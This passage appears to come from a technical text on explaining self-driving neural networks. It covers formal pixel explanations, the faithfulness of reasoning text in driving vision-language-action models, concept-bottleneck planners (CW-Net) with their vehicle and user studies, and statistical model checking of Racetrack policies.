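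Wu and colleagues' most realistic example is an aircraft that has to stay on its taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, software crops and shrinks it to 27 × 54 grey pixels, and a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. A controller then steers. With ε at 5%, the explanations contained the centre line and a more distant line, as expected. They also contained a patch of bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the network having to register where the centre line is absent. These explanations cover only the position estimate, which is part of perception, so an explanation of the steering would also have to cover the controller.

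Proofs take time. For these measurements, ε was 3%.

| Task and network | Time per explanation |
|---|---|
| Taxiing, small fully connected network | 1 min 55 s |
| Taxiing, larger fully connected network | 6 min 27 s |
| Taxiing, convolutional network | 2 h 27 min |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 3 h 36 min |

The number of checks grows with the number of pixels, and each check gets slower as the network grows. In the worst case, the time for one check on a typical network is thought to rise exponentially with the network's size. Wu and colleagues also tried a faster verification program that sometimes stops without an answer. With it, explaining a traffic-sign network with more than 100,000 units took about two and a half hours, but any pixel it left undecided had to stay in the explanation, which made the explanations larger than necessary. A follow-up, *Efficiently Computing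 Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), reports smaller explanations and shorter times. The networks in recent self-driving cars are far larger than any of these, and a single camera image of 448 × 280 pixels has 86 times as many pixels as the taxiing picture.

The benefit of VeriX's proof is clearest in a comparison with Anchors, a faster method that selects image regions which almost guarantee the output. On traffic signs, Anchors took 26 seconds and VeriX 14 minutes. Wu and colleagues kept the regions Anchors had selected and pasted other images over the rest. Only 15 of 100 explanations held through all 1,000 replacements per sign. The comparison favors VeriX, though, because its own guarantee covered changes of only 0.5% per pixel, much smaller than pasting in another image.

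The proof behind a sufficient reason covers only pixel changes no larger than ε. A child who steps onto an "irrelevant" part of the road changes those pixels by far more than 5%, so the proof does not show that the network would ignore her. The taxiing proofs also don't cover modest changes in brightness from the weather, although Wu and colleagues suggest they do. They hold the explanation's pixels fixed, and a cloud darkens those pixels along with all the others.

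A sufficient reason does not explain why its pixels matter. People have to interpret the pixels themselves, and they may see a centre line where the network is responding to something else. An image that keeps these pixels, changes the others by at most ε and produces a different output would refute the explanation, but no such image exists if the verification program is correct. The proof applies to the vehicle only as far as the network running there matches the verified one.

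### Reasoning text beside the trajectory

Passengers would rather have an explanation in words than a set of pixels, and some driving models now produce one. The British self-driving company Wayve released LINGO-1 in 2023. Wayve's *Robot car talk* describes it as an "open-loop driving commentator", which means it comments on the driving without controlling the car. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve trained it on commentary that its drivers gave as they drove. So when LINGO-1 produces "slowing for the cyclist", the phrase is good evidence of what a human driver would have said in that scene, but weaker evidence of why the driving network slowed.

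LINGO-2 followed in April 2024 (Wood, 2024, *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*). It drives as well as commenting, and was the first vision-language-action model (VLA) tested on public roads. A VLA takes in images and text and produces text and driving actions. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* presents LINGO-2 as linking language to driving in order to "determine and explain" behaviour, which is a much stronger claim than Wayve could make for a model that only comments.

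*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, details how the company trains such a model. The model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, and then produces a trajectory for about the next six seconds. At an all-way stop, for example, it wrote that the car was stopping because of the stop sign and oncoming traffic, and that the car had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup truck.

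The training starts from a model that already handles images and text, and has three stages:

1. **Actions.** The model learns to predict recorded trajectories, which engineers encode as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. A second, smaller network learns to turn random noise into a smooth trajectory, step by step, on the basis of what the main model has processed.
2. **Reasons.** The model learns to reproduce written reasons together with the trajectories of the same recorded drives. NVIDIA collected 700,000 such video segments.
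3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces several texts and trajectories for each scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The reasons in the second stage come from human annotators or from another AI model, GPT-5. For most manoeuvres, the labelling starts from a moment about half a second before the car reacted. Annotators first see only the two seconds up to that moment and list whatever might have influenced the decision. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or changing lane) and write a sentence linking it to causes they listed earlier. This order keeps them from citing events that had not happened yet. They must also prefer immediate causes, so if a car stops third in the queue at a red light, they give the car ahead as the cause, not the light. GPT-5 labels most of the data by a similar procedure,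 and humans verify about a tenth.

This is careful work, but the labels are an observer's judgement of why a recorded vehicle did something. They can't describe the network's computation, because the network had not yet learned from them. For *SimLingo* (2025), a model trained in a simulator, a program generates the labels. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the program fills in templates with the simulator's own data, producing phrases such as "due to pedestrian crossing". That avoids mistakes about what was in the scene, but these labels don't describe the network's computation either.

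The second stage of Alpamayo-R1's training maximises the probability of the reason r and the trajectory a given the observations o, which splits into two parts:

log π(r, a | o) = log π(r | o) + log π(a | o, r).

The first part improves when the text resembles what an annotator would write, and the second improves when the text helps predict the trajectory. The word "yield" helps with that prediction because the annotator chose it after seeing what the car did next. "To the cyclist" adds much less once the decision is known, since the cyclist is already in the images. This training therefore ties the trajectory more strongly to the manoeuvre in the text than to the cause.

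Some of NVIDIA's results fit this interpretation. On difficult scenes, a small version of the model trained only on trajectories missed the recorded path by an average of 0.99 metres in the best of six attempts. Adding labels for the movements, such as "gentle decelerate", reduced the error to 0.93 metres, and full reasons reduced it to 0.87. About half of the improvement therefore came from labels that gave no causes. The other half shows that reasons improve driving overall, but not that any particular reason is true of the decision it accompanies.

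*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that after the second stage the text may contradict the trajectory or mention things that aren't in the scene. The third stage is supposed to correct this with three rewards, including one for safe, smooth trajectories close to the recorded ones and one for consistency. To compute the consistency reward, a program translates the trajectory into simple movements, extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the car slows, "slowing for the cyclist" and "slowing for the shadow" therefore get the same consistency reward.

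The remaining reward is for the quality of the reasoning. A separate AI model compares the text with the annotated reason and grades it from 0 to 5. Suppose the network brakes because of a shadow, but a pedestrian nearby would have been a good reason to brake. Text that mentions the pedestrian gets a higher grade than text that mentions the shadow, even though the shadow is the faithful explanation. This stage raised the grades by 45% and consistency by 37%, but higher grades mean that the texts are closer to what annotators wrote, which is a measure of plausibility.

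*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) confirms from the published code that Alpamayo writes its text before it generates the trajectory. But this order does not show that the text influences the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the network that generates the trajectory draws on everything the main model has processed, including the images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. That network could in principle take everything it needs from the images, in which case the text would be a separate output that happens to appear earlier.

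The successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, keeps this division. NVIDIA describes a 32-billion-parameter model for reasoning and a 2-billion-parameter network for the trajectory, again with reinforcement learning at the end of training. In its announcement, NVIDIA advertises "inspectable decisions". Developers can inspect the text directly, but whether that amounts to inspecting the decision depends on how closely the two are connected.

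Two interventions can test the connection. A tester can remove the cyclist from the recorded scene and see whether the car still slows, or leave the scene alone and replace the text with "accelerating because the road is clear". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) takes a similar counterfactual approach. If the car slows whatever the text contains, the text does not control the trajectory, but "slowing for the cyclist" may still be true, because the cyclist may have influenced both the text and the trajectory. If the car still slows when the cyclist is removed, the cyclist was not needed for the decision, and the explanation has the same problem as the safety driver's story about the cone.

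## Explanation as the part of the computation that selects the action

A text explanation produced alongside a trajectory can be wrong without affecting the driving. If the explanation people read is instead the numbers used to select the manoeuvre, an error in it can also change the driving, which gives engineers a reason to fix it.

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Suppose a second model explains a network by imitating it. If the second model matched the network on every input, it could replace the network. So if people still need the network, the second model must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and someone who reads a single explanation can't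 tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models whose own workings they can follow.

The argument is sound for explanations that imitate the network, but many explanations don't. A counterfactual checked by running the network is a true statement about one decision, and it can't replace the network because it leaves out all the other decisions. Rudin separately objects that true explanations can leave out too much to be useful. A heat map, for example, shows where in the image the network got its information but not how the network used it. This objection is weaker against counterfactuals, because an engineer can use the fact that the car would have kept its speed if the wall had been two cells further away.

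Rudin also denies that readable models have to perform worse. In one of her main examples, a few rules about age and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. She argues this mainly for data in which each input already means something, and treats images as a harder case. In a self-driving car, perception starts from pixels, but many planners receive a list of road users with their positions and speeds, which is closer to the data in Rudin's example.

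### Decision trees distilled from networks

An older way to get a readable model from a neural network is to distil it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The tree for network A on the toy track needs only two questions. The first is whether the wall is near and, if it is, the second is whether the car is fast. The car brakes if both answers are yes and otherwise keeps speed. The tree agrees with the network in all four situations, so it could drive the car itself. Unlike the Shapley values, it also makes clear that the car brakes only when both conditions hold.

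Larger policies are harder to copy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, start by letting the network act in a simulator and fitting a tree to the recorded states and actions. Such a tree makes small mistakes, and these lead it into states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. The next step is therefore to let the tree act, record what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and fit the tree again. States in which a wrong action is costly get more weight, according to

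V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the reward that will follow action a, and V(s) is its estimate for the best action. The difference is small on an empty straight and large two cells from a wall. The resulting trees were simple enough to verify mathematically on small problems, such as a simplified version of the video game Pong.

A decision tree that drives the car is an exact account of every decision. Rudin's objection applies in full when a network drives and the tree only explains it. For example, if the car makes ten decisions a second, a tree that matches the network 99% of the time would differ from it on about six decisions a minute. Trees also need meaningful inputs, because a question about the brightness of one pixel is easy to read but doesn't explain anything. They also grow quickly, and a tree with 20 levels of questions can have over a million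 endings, although a person can still follow the 20 questions behind any one decision.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is a compromise that leaves most of the computation to a deep network and makes only the last step readable. Kenny and colleagues described it in a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026. The two versions report different human studies, so it matters which version a number comes from.

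CW-Net builds on concept bottleneck models. *What's in the Bottle*, a survey of these models, describes them as architectures that pass their predictions through intermediate concepts, which people should ideally be able to understand. CW-Net's concepts have names such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

Motional's planner first generates possible trajectories and then ranks them. In the preprint there are 146 candidates. For each candidate i, the network condenses the scene and the trajectory into a list of numbers zᵢ that nobody can read. A final layer R, the reward layer, turns this list into a score:

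rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

The planner chooses the candidate with the highest score. CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place, a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ) and r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ).

The list cᵢ has one number for each concept, and R′ receives nothing else. The car's display uses the same concepts.

In the invented example below, R′ is 3 times the value for making progress, minus 5 times the value for a stopped vehicle, minus 8 times the value for a cyclist.

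| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Making progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The car stops. It would have driven on if the stopped-vehicle value for the rejected candidate had been below 0.58, which an engineer can work out from the table without a search or a simulator. The reason for the stop lies in that rejected candidate, so a display that showed only the chosen path's concepts would give 0.1 for "approaching stopped vehicle" even though the car stopped because of a stopped vehicle.

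During training, Kenny and colleagues freeze the original planner's weights and train only the new parts. C learns from driving scenes labelled with the concepts, and the full system learns to drive like the original planner. Zewe reports that the dataset for the published version had 130 million examples. Because the weights are frozen, a company doesn't have to retrain a planner it has already tested. But C can only detect what zᵢ already contains. If the original planner doesn't encode cyclists in zᵢ, C can't learn to find them, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

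*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the new planner, CW-Net, drives almost as well as leading driving algorithms, with a difference in driving capability of less than 1%. The company that built the planner produced this figure, and an average over many drives could hide a larger difference in rare situations. The preprint reports an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95 for the ranker, the part that orders the candidates.

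CW-Net keeps the original model's weights frozen, and Zewe writes that it explains the planner "without altering the original deep learning model". However, a car that runs CW-Net no longer uses R to choose its path, so the explanations are about a new planner that behaves very much like the old one. This is consistent with Rudin's view as long as the new planner drives the car. If a company kept using R to choose the path and used CW-Net to explain it, the explanations would be wrong whenever the two planners disagreed.

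### What "causally faithful" guarantees

Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful" in Zewe's article, and the architecture does guarantee that the planner makes the same choice in two scenes if they have the same candidates with the same concept values. No post-hoc method provides this guarantee. A traffic cone can affect the ranking only by changing a concept value. In the language-producing models, by contrast, the network that generates the trajectory can use the images directly and ignore the text.

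The guarantee covers the units' values but not the accuracy of their labels. A unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" influences the ranking whatever it responds to, and training only pushes it towards the label. In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues report that the concept classifier has an accuracy of 54%, a recall of 77% (the share of true cases it finds) and a precision of 23% (the share of its reports that are true). If a concept applied in 100 cases, a classifier with these scores would report 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. Zewe writes that the large dataset makes it possible to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's scores. The published version's supplementary results also contain classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

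Surprisingly, a planner can rank trajectories well using concepts that are often wrong. One possible reason is harmless. Most driving is routine, so a few reliable concepts may be enough for it, and R′ can learn to give the unreliable ones little weight. Another possible reason is that the numbers carry information their labels leave out. The stopped-vehicle unit might give 0.8 for a parked lorry, 0.7 beside roadworks, and 0.6 at a bend where the recorded drivers usually slowed down. R′ could use all three values to slow the car correctly, but the display would show "approaching stopped vehicle" each time, which would be false in two of the three cases.

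An engineer can test whether the planner relies on what the labels mean by replacing the outputs of C with the correct labels and letting R′ rank the trajectories again. If it does, it should drive at least as well with the correct labels. If it drives worse, it was using something the labels don't describe. This test is easy to run on CW-Net because the engineer can change the concept values directly, which is an advantage over a heat map. *What's in the Bottle* finds that the rapid growth of research on concept bottlenecks has revealed many open challenges. Labels that fit their units badly are one of these challenges, and they matter a lot in a car.

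Even with a perfect concept classifier, a person could follow only the step from concepts to trajectory, because a deep network would still compute the concepts from sensor data. Someone who learns that the car stopped for a stopped vehicle, but can see that there isn't one, will want to know why the network detected it, and CW-Net has no further layer of concepts to explain that. Only the last layer therefore meets Rudin's standard of a model whose working a person can follow.

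### Three tests on a vehicle

Motional tested CW-Net on a vehicle with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. Tomov says the vehicle ran an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps", which the explanations were supposed to help find. The failures in these tests are therefore not evidence about the planner that Motional's robotaxis use today. Zewe mentions testing on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. The Rundown adds that a person was driving during the public-road recordings for one of the online studies.

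The preprint describes tests in three situations, with parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist. According to a footnote, the parked-cars test used a parallel variant instead of the architecture described above. In this variant, the concept classifier runs beside the planner and the concepts don't feed into the choice of trajectory, so the explanations are post-hoc. They may well have been accurate and useful to the driver, but they can't count as evidence for what is new about CW-Net, and the guarantee about concept values doesn't apply to them.

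At the traffic cone, the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no vehicle there. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, and that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and eventually fix the behaviour. The car stopped again after the cone was removed, which counts against the driver's theory. It doesn't confirm the display's explanation, because many other possible causes would also have remained without the cone.

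Replaying the scene with the stopped-vehicle value set to zero would test the display directly. If the planner then chose to drive on, that value was necessary for the stop. The engineer would still have to find out what had raised it. The planner may have detected a vehicle that wasn't there, or the unit may be mislabeled and respond to some feature of that stretch of road. With a precision of 23%, the second possibility deserves as much attention as the first. The distinction hardly matters to the safety driver, since the car will probably stop there again in either case, but it matters to the engineer because the two faults need different repairs.

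In the most instructive test, the vehicle stopped every time it came near a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, which made the driver more careful. Later analysis showed that the driver was right to be careful. The Rundown, citing the published paper, reports that the perception system had detected the cyclist but the experimental planner was not set up to use information about cyclists. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a backup system made an emergency stop.

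Here the concept display exposed a problem that the driver could not have found by watching the car. The planner was blind to cyclists, but twenty good stops in a row would have made the driver more confident in it. The driver could benefit from the display without knowing about the backup system, just by noticing that the car was stopping without the obvious reason.

But from a single low value, a driver can't tell whether the planner can't register cyclists or registered this one and classed the path as safe. The preprint reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.00 for the bicycle concept, so to two decimal places the classifier never correctly identified a bicycle. This is consistent with a planner that received no information about cyclists, and it means that the value would have been just as uninformative in scenes without a cyclist. The low value was therefore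 good evidence that the planner was generally blind to cyclists, but only for someone who knew that it stayed low every time.

### Explaining the planner and explaining the vehicle

Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but the cyclist test he describes in the same article contradicts this. The car braked because the backup system overrode the planner, and no concept triggered the backup system. The concept values correctly explained how the planner ranked its trajectories, but not why the car stopped.

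The difference is clear from the full chain of computation. Let G(x) be the set of candidate trajectories that the generator proposes in scene x. CW-Net's choice is

τ* = the candidate in G(x) with the highest R′(C(zᵢ)),

and the vehicle's motion is

m = B(x, τ*),

where B is the backup system. B passes τ* on to the controller if it considers the path safe, and otherwise brakes. The concepts explain how the planner picked τ* from G(x). They don't explain what is in G(x), how the network arrived at zᵢ, or what B does with τ*.

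The generator matters because the planner can only choose from the paths the generator produces. If a map error makes all 146 candidates end before a junction, the car will stop whatever the concept values are. The concepts only determine how it stops, for example whether it brakes early or late. But the display will still show whichever concept is highest at the time, and people will take it as the reason for the stop.

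The preprint reports a fourth situation, which Kenny and colleagues dropped because the trajectory generator had actually caused the car's behaviour. The explanation still swayed participants, which shows that people can find an explanation from this system convincing even when it names the wrong part of the car.

| Where the cause lies | Example | What the concepts reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, or the network's summary of the scene | A shadow looks like a stopped car (invented) | The stopped car, but not the shadow |
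| Trajectory generator | The fourth situation in the preprint | Nothing about the cause |
| Ranking of the candidates | The stop at the cone, if the display was right | The concept that lowered the score for driving on |
| Backup braking | The stop near the cyclist | At most that the planner was not responding to the cyclist |

These gaps come from where CW-Net sits in the vehicle, so a better concept classifier would not close them, but extra records could close some. A log of each time the backup system overrides the planner would have shown the cause of the cyclist stops immediately. Since the backup follows rules, the log could also include the rule it applied. Checking whether the candidates included any path past the obstacle would reveal faults in the generator. The concept values explain the stop only if the backup was inactive and such a path was available.

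The display already allows part of this comparison because it shows the concepts together with the planned trajectory. If the planned path continues past a cyclist while the car is braking hard, something other than the planner must be braking. An investigator could easily establish that from a recording, but a safety driver would have to notice it in a second or two while also watching the cyclist.

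The distinction also applies to other explanations of driving networks. A heat map of the planner's inputs would have left out the backup system too, as would a decision tree that reproduced the planner perfectly. But confusion is more likely when an explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, because the guarantee covers only one component, and passengers will probably think it covers the whole car.

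### The online studies

The vehicle tests involved too few situations to measure how much the explanations help people in general, so the researchers also ran studies online. One study, reported in the preprint, measured how strongly 120 participants agreed with a mistaken belief the safety driver had held, such as that the car had stopped because of the cone. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the comparison condition.

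That is a large difference, but participants who agree less with a false belief do not necessarily hold a true one. Any other confident explanation might have lowered their agreement, whether or not it was faithful. The fourth situation supports this concern, because the explanation there influenced people even though the cause lay elsewhere. To show that faithfulness matters, a study would need another group that sees believable concepts that played no part in the decision. If this group gave up the false belief just as readily, the benefit would come from having an alternative explanation, whether or not it was faithful.

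The published version reports different studies, which measure something closer to what a driver needs. The Rundown describes one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another on situational awareness with 99 participants who had passed attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a fairer comparison than no information, because any extra display might help people pay attention. In both studies, participants predicted the vehicle's behaviour better with the concepts, and in the second this was also true for surprising events.

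Predicting correctly is a better measure than disagreeing with a false belief, because a wrong explanation should eventually lead to wrong predictions. But the participants sat at a computer with no car to control, and neither version of the work measured whether safety drivers take over in time or take over unnecessarily when the display shows a false alarm. The closest evidence is the change in the safety driver's behaviour near the cyclist, which was a single case on a test vehicle.

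Timing may be the hardest of these problems for a display of concept values. On their project page, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner, according to The Rundown. They also note that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them. If a safety driver learns over several drives that the cyclist value never rises, they can act on that before the next cyclist appears. But a driver who first sees the value while the car is heading for a cyclist would do better to brake than to try to interpret it.

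## Explanation as measured knowledge of how the policy behaves

A measurement of how often the planner picks a path that hits a cyclist would have been as useful a warning to the safety driver as the concept display was. Researchers who treat driving networks as policies in a Markov decision process consider such measurements a large part of explaining a network.

Nobody can produce exact explanations of this kind for a car in real traffic, because nobody knows the probability of everything other road users might do. Baier and colleagues therefore advocate a "bottom-up approach to explainability", in which researchers begin with a driving world simple enough to measure, then add back fuel, road surfaces, other traffic and so on. In the simple world they set the probabilities themselves, so they can also calculate how well the best possible driver would do and compare the network with that.

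### Racetrack

The simple world is Racetrack, which began as a pencil-and-paper game. Its maps are grids of cells with walls, a start line and a goal line. The car's state is its position (x, y) and its velocity (dx, dy) in cells per step. At each step the policy chooses an acceleration (ax, ay), where ax and ay can each be −1, 0 or 1, so there are nine possible actions.

*Details of the Racetrack Jani Model*, by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, gives the exact rules for what happens next:

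1. With probability p, the acceleration takes effect and the new velocity is (dx + ax, dy + ay). Otherwise it fails and the velocity stays the same.
2. The car moves by the new velocity, so its new position is its old position plus (d′x, d′y).
3. The run ends in a crash if the car leaves the grid or its path crosses a wall cell. It ends in success if the path reaches a goal cell first.

Suppose a car at (4, 4) with velocity (3, 1) chooses the acceleration (−1, −1). If the acceleration takes effect, the velocity becomes (2, 0) and the car lands on (6, 4). If it fails, the velocity stays (3, 1) and the car lands on (7, 5). The program also checks the cells in between, here (5, 4) and (6, 5), so a fast car can't jump over a wall.

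Failed accelerations represent a slippery road and are the only source of randomness. The policy always receives the car's true position and speed, so perception errors can't cause a crash in Racetrack. Crashes come from the policy's decisions, failed accelerations, or both.

Most experiments use three maps. Barto-small is a short track with a left turn before the goal, Barto-big is a longer one with several bends, and Ring is a loop with two routes to the goal.

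### The network and its rewards

In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to drive on these maps. Each network has 15 inputs: the position and velocity (four numbers), the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, and the sum of those two distances. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and nine outputs, one for each acceleration. Its 5,769 weights and biases are few by current standards, but still far too many for anyone to work out a driving style by reading them.

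Each output estimates how much reward the car will collect if it takes that action now and then follows the same policy. In training, the network drives thousands of runs, called episodes, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to bring the estimates closer to the rewards that follow.

Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and crashing loses between 20 and 50, depending on the setting. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, to encourage short routes. Gros and colleagues chose these numbers because the networks learned well with them, not to measure how bad a crash is. With larger penalties, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they learned to crash quickly.

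The total discounted reward, called the return, can therefore rise while safety falls. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 20 steps but crashes one time in ten, and another takes 40 steps and never crashes. Arriving after 20 steps is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁹ = 82.6 points, so even with the largest penalty the fast policy earns about 0.9 × 82.6 − 0.1 × 50 = 69 on average. The safe policy earns 100 × 0.99³⁹ = 67.6. Training would favour the fast policy, and an engineer who saw only the return would think it better.

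### A braking calculation

For very simple situations, the crash probability can be worked out by hand. Suppose the car is heading straight for a wall with no room to steer. It brakes at every step until it stops, and each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.2. Let C(v, d) be the probability of a crash at speed v with the wall d cells ahead, so that moving d cells or more means hitting it. Then

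C(v, d) = 0.8 × H(v − 1, d) + 0.2 × H(v, d),

where H(u, d) is the probability of a crash once the new speed is u. It is 0 if u is 0, because the car has stopped, and 1 if u is at least d, because the car hits the wall in this step. In all other cases the car moves u cells and the same problem starts again closer to the wall, so H(u, d) = C(u, d − u).

At speed 3 with the wall six cells ahead, the calculation needs these rows:

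| Speed | Wall ahead | If braking works (0.8) | If braking fails (0.2) | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stops | hits the wall | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | stops | speed 1, wall 1 ahead: 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3 | stops | speed 1, wall 2 ahead: 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 1 | hits the wall | hits the wall | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | speed 1, wall 1 ahead: 0.2 | hits the wall | 0.36 |
| 2 | 4 | speed 1, wall 3 ahead: 0.008 | speed 2, wall 2 ahead: 0.36 | 0.0784 |
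| 3 | 3 | speed 2, wall 1 ahead: 1 | hits the wall | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | speed 2, wall 4 ahead: 0.0784 | speed 3, wall 3 ahead: 1 | 0.263 |

If braking always worked, the car would stop after three cells. But with the wall six cells ahead, a failed first attempt leaves the car three cells from the wall at speed 3, and a crash is then unavoidable. That failure accounts for 0.2 of the 0.263 crash probability. With the wall seven cells ahead, the car can survive a first failure, and the crash probability falls by roughly half, to 0.8 × 0.0477 + 0.2 × 0.488 = 0.136.

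The policy in this example, "always brake", is about as interpretable as a policy can be. Yet someone reading it could not tell that the car crashes about one time in four from six cells and about one time in seven from seven cells. We have to calculate or measure how a policy behaves, whether it is a neural network or a simple rule.

### Measuring a network by simulation

A calculation like this needs every state the car might reach, and even the ordinary Barto-big map has millions of states once speed is included. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) estimates the probability from repeated runs instead. Gros and colleagues added it to the Modest Toolset, a set of programs for analysing probabilistic models. It works as follows:

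1. The researcher chooses a start cell and an outcome to measure, such as eventually crashing or reaching the goal without a crash. The car starts at a standstill.
2. The simulator passes the current state to the network, which returns an acceleration.
3. The simulator decides at random whether the acceleration takes effect, moves the car and checks its path for walls and goal cells.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has made 10,000 moves.
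5. The simulator starts new runs from the same cell until the estimate is precise enough. The estimate is the share of runs that ended in the chosen outcome.
6. The researcher repeats all this for the other cells and colours the map by the results.

Like many post-hoc methods, DSMC needs only the network's actions, so it works just as well for a decision tree or a hand-written program.

Gros and colleagues measured both outcomes because a car can avoid crashes by never moving. The networks did not learn to maximise either outcome, so one advantage of the method is that engineers can train with whatever rewards work and then measure the outcomes they care about.

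"Precise enough" has an exact meaning here. If q is the true probability and q̂ the estimate, the chance that they differ by more than 0.01 must be below 5%. One of the statistical methods available in the tool, the Okamoto bound, guarantees

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

for n runs and any error ε. With ε = 0.01 and 5% on the right-hand side, n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs for a single start cell. Methods that take account of how much the outcomes vary usually need fewer. The usual approximation, 1.96² × q(1 − q) / ε², gives about 9,600 runs if the car crashes half the time, 7,400 for the braking example and 380 if it crashes one time in a hundred. Gros and colleagues saw this effect when they measured a hand-written policy that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. It took more risks than the networks, so its results varied more and it needed more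 runs.

An error of 0.01 is small for a car that crashes in a quarter of its runs, but too large to be useful for one that crashes once in a thousand, because an estimate of zero would also be within the limit. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 1.8 million per cell with the Okamoto bound. The 5% chance of a larger error also applies to each cell separately. Barto-big has about 550 free cells, so around 27 of them could be off by more than 0.01 without violating the guarantee. Those errors hardly affect a conclusion about a whole bend, but a single odd cell is worth measuring again.

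### What the measurements found

Gros and colleagues first tested the networks with the highest returns for each map, with accelerations failing 20% of the time, as in training. On Barto-small, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, though noticeably higher in the left turn before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 for starting points across large parts of the map. The risk generally grew with the distance to the goal, which makes sense because a longer drive offers more chances to crash.

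A crash probability of 0.5 does not by itself show that a network drives badly, because the road might be so slippery that no policy could do better. For maps of moderate size, a program can find the best achievable probability by working through every state and action. In a stress test on Barto-big, Gros and colleagues took a network trained with a failure rate of 20%, raised the rate to 50%, and compared how often it still reached the goal with the best achievable probability of doing so. Even the best possible policy could no longer guarantee reaching the goal. In the braking example, the same change raises the crash probability from 0.263 to 0.719, although no policy could brake harder.

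The network matched the best policy only close to the goal line and did much worse elsewhere, so the slippery road can't be the whole explanation for its failures. But the comparison is harsh, because the best policy was calculated for a failure rate of 50% and the network had never driven on such a road. Some of the gap may come from poor training, and some from a lack of caution that the network had no reason to learn. Measuring the gap at 20% as well would help separate these two causes. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to accept the network, but an engineer needs it to know whether to train for longer or on worse roads.

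Another experiment tested whether the return is a good guide to when training should stop. On Barto-big, the return was highest after 90,000 episodes and slightly lower after 70,000, so an engineer who looked only at the return would choose the later network. DSMC showed that the extra 20,000 episodes had raised the chance of reaching the goal overall, but had lowered it to below 0.25 in an area near the start, where a car is most likely to be. The return is an average, so gains across most of the map can hide a large drop in one part of it.

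On the Ring map, when every training episode began on the start line, the network first reached the goal only after about 17,000 episodes, and happened to take the bottom route. From then on, training rewarded that route so consistently that the network never learned the other one. Measurements showed that the network had completely ignored the top part of the map. Watching the car drive from the start line would never reveal this gap, because it would always take the bottom route. The gap would matter only if something put the car on the other side, such as a closed road or a different starting point.

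Gros and colleagues then trained a network on episodes that started at random points across the map. It reached the goal soon after training began and learned to drive on both sides. No one would have found this remedy from the learning curves. The curves can't be compared directly, because episodes with random starts often begin near the goal and earn more reward for that reason alone.

The group later built such measurements into training. The Perspicuous Computing project's web page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes "evaluation stages" in which DSMC searches for weak regions at regular intervals, and training then concentrates on those regions. The project reports significant improvements. Nobody has to understand the network for this, because the measurements go straight into the next round of training.

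### Following individual runs

A heat map gives one number per cell, so an engineer who finds a dangerous cell still doesn't know where the crashes happen or what leads up to them. Because every run in these experiments starts at a standstill, the heat map also leaves out the danger of arriving in a cell at speed, which was the problem in the braking example.

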